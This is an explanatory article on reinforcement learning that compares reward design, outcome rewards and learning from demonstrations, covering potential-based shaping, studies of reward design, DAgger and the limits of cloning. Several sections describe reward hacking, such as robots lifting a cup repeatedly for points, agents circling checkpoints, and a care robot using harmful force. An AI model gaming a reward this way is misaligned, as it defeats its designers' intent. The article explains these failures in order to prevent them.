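# Reward design versus learning from demonstrations, and how each copes with a changed task

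## What are the ways of telling an agent what to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and video games, control robots and reason in language. A designer can write the reward by hand, as a formula that gives reward for steps that look useful. If the task already has a score or a winner, the designer can use that instead. The designer can also leave rewards aside and give the agent recordings of somebody doing the job well, an approach studied in the neighbouring field of imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations.

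After an agent first succeeds at a task, an engineer may add a second robot, change the rules or move the setup to another room, and part of the specification may then need redoing. The way the engineer originally specified the task affects which part that is and how much work it takes.

### States, actions and rewards

At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, written $s$. For a robot at a dinner table, the state includes where the plates, the cups and its own arms are. The agent then picks an action $a$, such as closing a gripper. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, $\pi$, which is now usually a neural network that gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every available action. The surroundings move to a new state and the agent receives a reward $r$, a single number. Teaching notes from Gureckis Lab compare this number to a grade in a class. The grade is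 higher when the student does well, but nobody could work out from it alone how to answer a question on the test. In supervised learning, by contrast, every training example comes with the right answer.

The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 point is worth 0.35 if it arrives after ten steps and 0.12 if it arrives after twenty, so finishing a job sooner scores higher even without a reward term for speed. Much of the field assumes that any goal can be expressed as a discounted sum of rewards to be maximised. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this belief, the "reward hypothesis", among three implicit assumptions and argues for relaxing them.

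The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$ and its own reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The joint actions of all the agents determine both the next state and each agent's reward (*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The agents are a team if their reward functions are identical and competitors if the functions are opposed, but a game can also fall between these two cases.

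With several agents, there is no longer a simple best policy, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. Theorists look for an equilibrium instead. The most popular kind is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also describes a shortcut, which is to treat the other agents as a source of noise in the environment and use single-agent methods. This ignores how much the agents can change each other's tasks. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the robotics company Figure writes of two humanoid robots making a bed together that "every action one robot takes redefines the problem the other is solving."

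### One table, specified three ways

Suppose two robots have to move ten dishes from a dinner table into a tub, in episodes of 400 time steps.

A designed dense reward is a hand-written reward that gives points for many intermediate events. A first attempt might give a robot 1 point for picking up a dish and 5 for putting it in the tub, and deduct 2 points when arms collide and 20 when something breaks. The human supplies the list of events, the code or sensors that detect each one, a weight for each, and a rule for who gets the points. For example, if two robots lift a heavy tray together, the human must decide whether each earns the full point or half of it. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) raises the same question about two robots lifting a tabletop in an imagined furniture warehouse. In that story, the robots end up repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw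 for points.

The dinner table reward has the same flaw. The pair can earn at most 60 points, by clearing all ten dishes. Lifting a cup and setting it down again takes two steps and earns 1 point, so a robot that does only this for a whole episode collects 200. Scoring highly on the stated reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. Doubling the reward for the tub raises the total for clearing the table to 110, which is still less than the robot gets from lifting the cup repeatedly. A better fix is to take the point back whenever a dish returns to the table. This is close to a restricted class of extra rewards that provably cannot change which policy is best.

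A game-rule reward depends only on the outcome that the task defines. Here both robots might receive 1 point when the table is empty and nothing is broken, and 0 otherwise, so juggling a cup now earns nothing. The human supplies a test of success and a place, usually a simulator, where the agents can fail many times. But untrained robots moving at random may never clear the table, and until they do, every attempt earns 0. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) identifies this as the standard problem with yes-or-no completion signals in robotics. Both robots also receive the point if one of them stood idle, so the reward gives very little help with credit assignment, which is the problem of working out which action or which agent caused an outcome. Unlike chess, clearing a dinner table has no official rules, so somebody still has to decide whether a table with a crumpled napkin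 on it counts as empty.

To teach by demonstration, a human supplies recordings of the task, which for two robots means recordings of both working together. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. It trains the policy to give high probability to the actions the demonstrators took, by minimising the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the recorded steps. For physical robots, the recordings often come from people steering the machines remotely, and the total can be large. Figure's *Helix*, an earlier announcement in which two humanoids put away groceries together, reports a training set of about 500 hours.

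Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour, and an agent can then train on that reward. This is attractive, according to Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because a reward is a compact description of a task that people can inspect and optimise afresh in a new environment. However, many different rewards explain the same behaviour, so the recordings do not determine which one is correct.

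One research task with all three specifications is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it.

- The outcome reward is 20 points to both players for each soup served.
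- To speed up learning, the researchers added smaller payments for putting an onion in the pot, for picking up a dish while soup is cooking and for collecting the soup. Adding intermediate rewards to a sparse one in this way is called reward shaping. They faded these payments to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only served soup counted.
- They also recorded pairs of people playing, and kept between 12 and 17 recordings for each of five kitchen layouts, each about 1,200 steps long. They cloned policies from these, chiefly to serve as simulated human partners for other agents.

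An early post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats imitation and direct evaluation as answers to the same question. It imagines an agent A in an open-ended environment with no simple goal, and a helper H who is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The question is how to use H to compute a reward that A can maximize by making good decisions too. One way is for H to score what A did. Another is for H to do the task and for A to earn reward for behaving like H. A third is to infer what H is pursuing from H's behaviour and reward A for achieving it.

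Evaluation requires H to recognise good behaviour. If A is supposed to draw a picture but alters an existing one instead, H may not notice, since spotting the copy can require checking every existing picture. Imitation requires H to produce behaviour that A can copy. If H stacks blocks quickly and well, a clumsier A that imitates H will stack them quickly and knock the tower over. A would do better to stack slowly, but H never demonstrates that.

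### Three ways for a task to change

The first kind of change adds agents, as when a third robot joins the two at the table. The second changes the rules or goals, as when the host now wants leftovers saved. The third changes the surroundings or dynamics but not the goal, as when the table is longer or the cups are heavier.

*Overcooked* provides real examples of the last two. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), some kitchens have tomatoes and new recipes, and the paper lists their shaping rewards in a separate table. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) kept the game but added four new kitchen layouts. The study could reuse existing recordings and cloned players for the old layouts, but it collected new recordings from human players for the new ones, with 28 to 31 usable recordings per kitchen.

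These kinds of change can overlap. For a robot already at the table, a new partner is also a change in the surroundings, one that continues as the partner learns. The distinction is still useful because a specification can keep working under one kind of change and fail under another.

### Measuring the work and the mistakes

Design effort here means the human work of specifying a task: writing reward terms, tuning weights, inspecting training runs and collecting demonstrations. Much of this work goes unreported. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, so many researchers have never had to specify a reward themselves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how this work was done. The teams behind eight publications described how they had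 designed their rewards, and all eight had used some form of trial and error: they wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at the result, and changed the weights or terms. Only one of the ten papers the review focused on gave its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step in full.

This is why lines of code are a poor measure. Changing the 5 to a 10 in the table-clearing reward is easy, but finding out whether it helped takes a full training run and somebody to watch the robots afterwards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which studies systems that use language models to write rewards, also finds that most of these rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly retune the coefficients. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, a language model wrote eight candidate rewards, and the length of their code would not have shown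 how differently they performed. The best trained a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst trained one that never succeeded.

Code length understates the design effort behind demonstrations even more, because the program that clones a policy is short and standard. Carroll and colleagues' design effort also included discarding recordings in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, designing by hand a 64-number summary of the kitchen for the clones to learn from, and adding a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps stuck in one place.

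Better measures of effort exist, but few studies use them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had participants write rewards for grid-world navigation and asked them how fast and how easy the process was. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) looked at perceived mental workload and the time practitioners spent choosing between candidate rewards. Neither study shows how an hour of tuning reward weights compares with an hour of steering a robot arm to demonstrate a task, so comparisons of effort across methods remain rough.

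The other quantity to track is specification error, the gap between the behaviour the designer wants and the behaviour the reward or the data favours. The iterative-design literature has a compact way to write down what the designer is after:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy produced by training on $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the designer's measure of how good that policy is. The agent optimizes only $R$, even though the designer cares about $F$. A reward function can therefore fail by rewarding the wrong behaviour, or by rewarding the right behaviour so rarely that the agent never learns it. Roy counts both misaligned behaviour and slow learning as results of poor specification.

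Writing down $F$ is no easier than writing down $R$. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a simulated care robot that scored well on its benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Demonstrations can also fail to capture the intended behaviour, because the data favour whatever the demonstrators did, including their bad habits, and contain nothing about situations they never encountered.

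### The claim

Much of the literature on multi-agent learning holds that hand-written rewards scale badly. Yu and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that agents may have quite different goals and ways of perceiving and acting, so tuning their rewards by hand gets harder with each agent added. Su and colleagues go much further and call reward design "manageable" for one agent and "intractable" for many. Researchers often propose imitation as the remedy. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that a reward may leave out something important about the task, and proposes learning each agent's policy from recordings of experts interacting. Combining these arguments and extending them to games that keep their own score gives the claim that designers must rewrite dense rewards as a task grows, but can keep using demonstrations and game outcomes unchanged.

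Learning from demonstrations can also take a lot of human effort. Su and colleagues write that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, needs human input that "scales poorly with task complexity and agent count". They prefer to have language models write the rewards. The robotics company Figure trains its robots on demonstrations, but says that teaching a robot one new behaviour has conventionally taken either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. It calls both prohibitively expensive for a robot that has to cope with a home.

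## When do extra rewards speed up learning without changing the task?

An untrained agent may never earn a reward that arrives only at the end of a task. If a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, it will succeed at random about once in a million attempts, and it gets no credit for an attempt with nine correct choices.

Learning stays slow even after the first success. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, a standard method, updates this estimate after each step:

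$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the final action. A later attempt through the same states changes the estimate for the action before it, and so on back to the start.

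Reward shaping helps because it immediately rewards early steps in the right direction. But these extra rewards can add up to more than the reward for the task itself, as they did for the robot that kept lifting a cup.

### The agent that circles

Take a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that pays 10 points and ends the episode, and a checkpoint on the way that pays 1 point per visit. The designer expects the agent to pass the checkpoint once. By stepping off it and back on, however, the agent can collect the point every second step, which is worth

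$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 50$$

Passing the checkpoint once and then reaching the goal earns at most 11, so the best policy under this reward never finishes the task.

A smaller bonus helps only in some layouts. At 0.1 points per visit, circling is worth about 5 points. A goal 20 steps away is worth 8.2 after discounting, so the agent goes there. A goal 100 steps away is worth only 3.7, so the agent circles instead. A designer who tuned the bonus in a small room would have to retune it for a large one.

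In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, getting closer to the goal earned a reward, but moving further from it carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

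Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of states with a goal worth 100 points at the right end. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, so stepping right and then back left gains it 1 point overall. Without discounting, the agent can earn more than 100 points by going back and forth for long enough.

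### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the form that the payments and charges should take. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. On top of the task's own reward, each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

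$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $T$ steps, with each payment discounted according to when it arrives, the extra rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The discounted sum of the extra rewards telescopes because each state between the first and the last adds its discounted potential when the agent enters and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves. This leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode does end, the designer makes that term zero by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did.

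For the circling agent, let the checkpoint have potential 1 and every other state potential 0. Stepping onto the checkpoint gives a reward of 0.99. Stepping off gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. Each loop therefore earns exactly zero, so the agent again gains only by reaching the goal.

The discount factor inside $F$ matters. In the dinner table example, taking back the point whenever a dish returned to the table was almost, but not quite, a safe reward. If lifting a cup earns 1 point and setting it down one step later loses 1, discounting makes the penalty count for slightly less than the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, each lift and return yields a net gain of 0.01, which adds up to about 0.5 over an endless run.

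The proof that the best policies stay the same starts from the Bellman equation, which the best achievable values satisfy:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

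This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ as its solution. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so near-best policies stay near-best too. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change apart from rescaling the whole reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the task.

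*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two behaviours if and only if they have the same distribution of starting states. For example, a robot that starts with half the table cleared has a different starting potential, $\Phi(s_0)$, from one that starts with a full table, so their shaped scores are not comparable.

A good potential estimates the return still to come. If $\Phi$ equalled the best achievable value of every state, the shaped task would have a best value of zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step and moved in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose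 with each flag it collected.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with $\Phi$ added to its value estimates. The potential acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects. An outdated potential may therefore slow learning after a change of room, but unlike the fixed bonus of 0.1, it cannot make circling the best policy.

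### Several agents

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the guarantee to Markov games by proving that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If all other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever it does, so a switch of policy that did not raise its return before shaping does not raise it afterward. The argument applies to each agent separately, so it holds whether the designer shapes one agent's reward or everyone's.

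Most games have more than one equilibrium, though, and shaping can influence which one the agents reach because it changes what they try early in training. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-agent game. The first agent can choose a safe branch that pays 9. Otherwise, both agents must pick between two actions, earning 10 if their choices match and losing 10 if they differ. The three equilibria are playing safe, matching on the first action, and matching on the second.

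The researchers trained pairs of Q-learning agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents achieved the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that was high where their choices matched raised this to 100%. A misleading potential, high where their choices differed, lowered it to 0%. These agents settled on the safe branch, which is still an equilibrium of the original game, rather than learning to mismatch. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the unshaped agents.

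In a fourth condition, the agents received fixed bonuses that did not come from a potential, including 30 points for entering the state where their choices differed. They learned to make different choices, which no equilibrium of the original game allows. When bad advice was given through a potential, the agents lost only one point, because the safe branch happened to give nearly as many points as the best outcome. The loss could be much larger in a game whose equilibria differ more in reward.

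### Why most rewards lack the guarantee

Most hand-written rewards directly reward a desirable condition, which can be scored by a function $\Phi$. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares direct and potential-based rewards on a walking humanoid robot, describes a direct reward as giving the value of $\Phi$ at every step and a potential-based reward as giving the improvement in $\Phi$. For example, a humanoid that stands upright receives a direct posture bonus at every step, while a potential-based bonus rewards it for getting up and gives nothing further for staying up.

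The direct version is appropriate if good posture is part of what the designer wants, but unsafe if it is only a hint about how to walk. To apply the guarantee, the designer therefore has to write down the true reward separately from the hints, and designers often do not. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined 19 publications and judged that 13 clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other cars or steering straight. It examined eight of these in detail. None identified which parts of the reward were the real objective and which were shaping, or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policies. Only one acknowledged an undesirable effect: its cars always tried to stay in the middle of the track and so did not take the best line.

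Some hints also do not fit the formula, because $\Phi$ depends only on the state. A bonus for steering straight, for example, depends on the action. Devlin and Kudenko mention an extension that covers actions, and they expect its guarantee to hold in games as well.

Another option is to make the shaping temporary, as Carroll and colleagues did in *Overcooked*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests a similar approach to collision penalties. A heavy penalty at the start of training can teach a car to stay parked, so the designer could start with a light one and raise it to its proper weight as the driving improves. Once the shaping ends, the agent trains on the true reward. But in a game with several equilibria, the agents may already have settled into the one that the early shaping rewards favoured.

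The same review used the finished driving rewards to compare an imaginary car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the car that crashed a higher total. The review also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn a higher reward. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as the review's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, although one reward was for a racing game, where that standard hardly applies.

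Even so, the review found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained driving policies. It suggests that trial and error had probably removed them, since a designer who sees a car going in circles will change the reward. Designers can therefore manage without a guarantee if they keep inspecting the results, but they may have to repeat that work whenever the task changes.

### How people write rewards

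For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people trained in the field, over half of them doctoral students, design a reward for a simple task called Hungry Thirsty. The task puts an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

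Participants had only four numbers to choose, yet 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards made the right policy optimal, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Shaping was unnecessary because all the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

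The most common cause of failure was also what made the agent circle. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good each seemed, and only 30% commented on how rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The ranking is reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty.

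Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can work well with one learning algorithm and fail with another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. Under one reward, agents were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. So a designer may have to retune a dense reward after changing only the learning method.

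Giving designers better feedback might reduce the number of bad rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. All of them could compare pairs of recorded landings, see which one an expert preferred and check how their own reward scored each. Six also saw a single number for how closely their reward's rankings matched the expert's. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

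With groups this small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The lower average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, the same as if one reward had been perfect and four useless. The score also saved little work. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it, although those who had it reported a 30% lower mental workload.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found little evidence that people specify tasks more accurately by stating only the desired end state than by writing a reward. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a set of blocks being stacked and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified the behaviour in each video both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by giving scores to combinations of facts and actions.

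Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. Many participants had included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it puts down before the end. In a second version with five new participants, the videos showed when facts stopped being true, and 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. In another version, 15 people scored only facts, not actions, and 67% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. A separate group of 15 predicted behaviour from a finished specification and was right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards.

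Writing rewards still took more effort than writing goals. In the main study it took about 1.8 times as long, participants rated the workload higher, and 87% found goals easier to specify. Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary, partly because the tasks were small and had no randomness. The agents also could not get stuck in loops, so no participant could have made the mistake that sent the bicycle round in circles.

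## How much do demonstrations pin down?

People who struggle to write a correct reward can often still do the task and record themselves. The recording shows which action the demonstrator took in each state they visited. It doesn't show what they would have done in other states, which is a problem for behavioural cloning, or what they were trying to achieve, which inverse reinforcement learning has to estimate.

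### How a clone drifts off course

When a cloned policy runs on its own, its actions determine which states come next. If a cloned driver steers slightly too far left, the car ends up closer to the verge than the human ever took it. The recordings contain no example of steering back from there, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too. When other agents share the task, their reactions can also lead the clone into unfamiliar states.

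Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's states. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + \epsilon T^2$$

The bound has two factors of $T$ because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, equivalent to spoiling every step of the episode. If each mistake spoiled only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be $\epsilon T$, or about 1.

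The bound of 100 is higher than the actual loss for these numbers, but wasted steps do grow much faster than the length of the task. If a table-clearing robot has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step and wastes every step from then on, it wastes about half a step on average over 10 steps and about 37 over 100. A task ten times as long therefore leads to about seventy times as many wasted steps.

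### Asking the expert again

The obvious remedy is to collect examples in the states the clone reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts by cloning a policy from ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the clone and has the expert label each state the clone visits with the right action. It adds these labeled states to the existing data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor clone may reach states that a better one never would.

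The best policy from this process satisfies

$$J(\text{DAgger}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,\epsilon_N T + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve across the states collected in $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The important quantity is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When a driver can return to the lane within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound is linear in $T$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, as when a robot smashes the only serving bowl, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

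DAgger therefore needs a task in which mistakes are easy to repair, and an expert who stays available throughout training. Its guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. A human expert also has to judge situations out of context, for example by saying how far to turn the wheel while the clone steers the car. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing video game with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both.

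DAgger is more practical when the expert is another AI system, because a program can answer such questions continuously. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models that work on software. A teacher model takes some of the steps and labels the steps the student takes. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did consistently better with this method than with plain fine-tuning on demonstrations.

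### When plain cloning is enough

In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that cloning can avoid the horizon penalty without asking the expert anything. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate the result for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose there are $N$ recorded episodes, the learner chooses among $B$ possible policies that include the expert's own, and no episode can earn more than $R$ in total. Leaving out minor factors, the clone then falls short of the expert by at most

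$$\frac{R \log B}{N}$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the episode. Longer episodes give the clone more chances to stray, but also more actions to learn from. If one network handles every step, its error rate per step is roughly inversely proportional to the total number of recorded actions, so the two effects cancel. The older bound is still correct, but it takes the error rate per step as given and does not account for the extra data.

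The guarantee also depends on the training loss. Minimising the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ amounts to fitting the probability of the whole recorded sequence of actions. Foster and colleagues showed that squared error and other common losses do not do as well. If the task gives reward at every step, $R$ grows with the horizon, so the learned policy can still lose more reward on a longer task.

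Under these conditions, no interactive method can beat cloning in general if researchers measure the expert's work in episodes. Li and Zhang measure it in labelled states instead, because labelling one state takes much less work than labelling a thousand. In their variant of DAgger, the expert labels a single state from each run of the clone. Its guarantee is better than cloning's if an interactive label takes much less than $R/\mu$ times as much work as a recorded one, where $\mu$ plays the same role as $u$ above. For example, if a task is worth 100 points and the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of 2, an interactive label must take well under 50 times as much work. In simulated robot tasks 1,000 steps long, the method matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, although it gained less on the easier ones.

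Other replies drop one of Foster and colleagues' assumptions. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator who sometimes slips and a learner who wants to perform as well as the demonstrator would without the slips. If the demonstrator slips on 5% of steps, about one 100-step recording in 170 has no slips. At 200 steps, it is one in 28,000. In the worst case, the number of recordings that cloning needs grows at the same exponential rate, even if the learner knows exactly how often and how the demonstrator slips. If the learner can ask the same unreliable demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches, the number grows only polynomially.

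Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models that add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each step. When the teacher made no errors, students trained by cloning learned fastest. When the teacher had a 20% chance of error at each token, cloned students learned nothing even after more than a million interactions, while students trained with the researchers' interactive method reached perfect accuracy. Standard interactive training also failed. It samples the student's actions at random, whereas their method always runs the most likely one, so the result also depends on how the student's actions are chosen during training.

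A clone may also be unable to represent the expert's policy, for instance because a person steering a robot can see things that its cameras don't capture. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors then grow with the horizon again. On their measure of the mismatch between whole episodes, cloning can do worse than the best available policy by a factor proportional to the number of steps. The same limit applies to any method that adds up a loss step by step, including interactive ones. Better methods exist in theory but require impractical amounts of computation.

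Robots pose a further difficulty because steering angles and joint positions are continuous. A clone can often choose exactly the right word or chess move, but its steering angle is almost always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

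The proof covers clones that compute one smooth, predictable action at a time. Policies that sample from a learned distribution of actions did better in the simulation, and executing four or eight actions between observations helped further. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

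These are worst cases, and they may matter less in practice with more data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined why robot policies often succeed more when they carry out several actions between observations. Compounding errors explained a significant part of this only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

With a reward inferred from the recordings, an agent could work out for itself what to do in states they never covered. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition is that the demonstrator's action always leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would:

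$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

$P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the return from following the demonstrator's policy from $s'$ onwards.

Demonstrations settle little about the reward, even for a robot with only two possible positions, a window and a door. At each step the robot can stay or move, and in the recordings it always goes to the door and stays there. Suppose each step at the window gives a reward of $x$, each step at the door gives $y$, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the recorded behavior, being at the door is worth $10y$ and being at the window is worth $x + 9y$. That behavior is optimal whenever $10y \ge x + 9y$, which simplifies to $y \ge x$. The recordings therefore show only that the door's reward is at least as large as the window's.

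A reward of 0 at the window and 1 at the door therefore explains the behaviour, but so do rewards of 0 and 100, 5 and 6, or −1 and 0. A reward of 0 in both places also explains it, because every policy then earns the same reward, which makes them all optimal, including this one.

The choice of reward makes no difference to a robot that only repeats the old behaviour, but it can matter as soon as something changes. Suppose the robot now loses 1 point for moving, and the window gives 0 points. Going to the door has a return of $9y - 1$, where $y$ is the door's reward, and staying at the window has a return of 0. Door rewards of 1 and 0.1 both explained the original recordings perfectly, but the robot should now go to the door if the reward is 1, for a return of 8, and stay at the window if it is 0.1.

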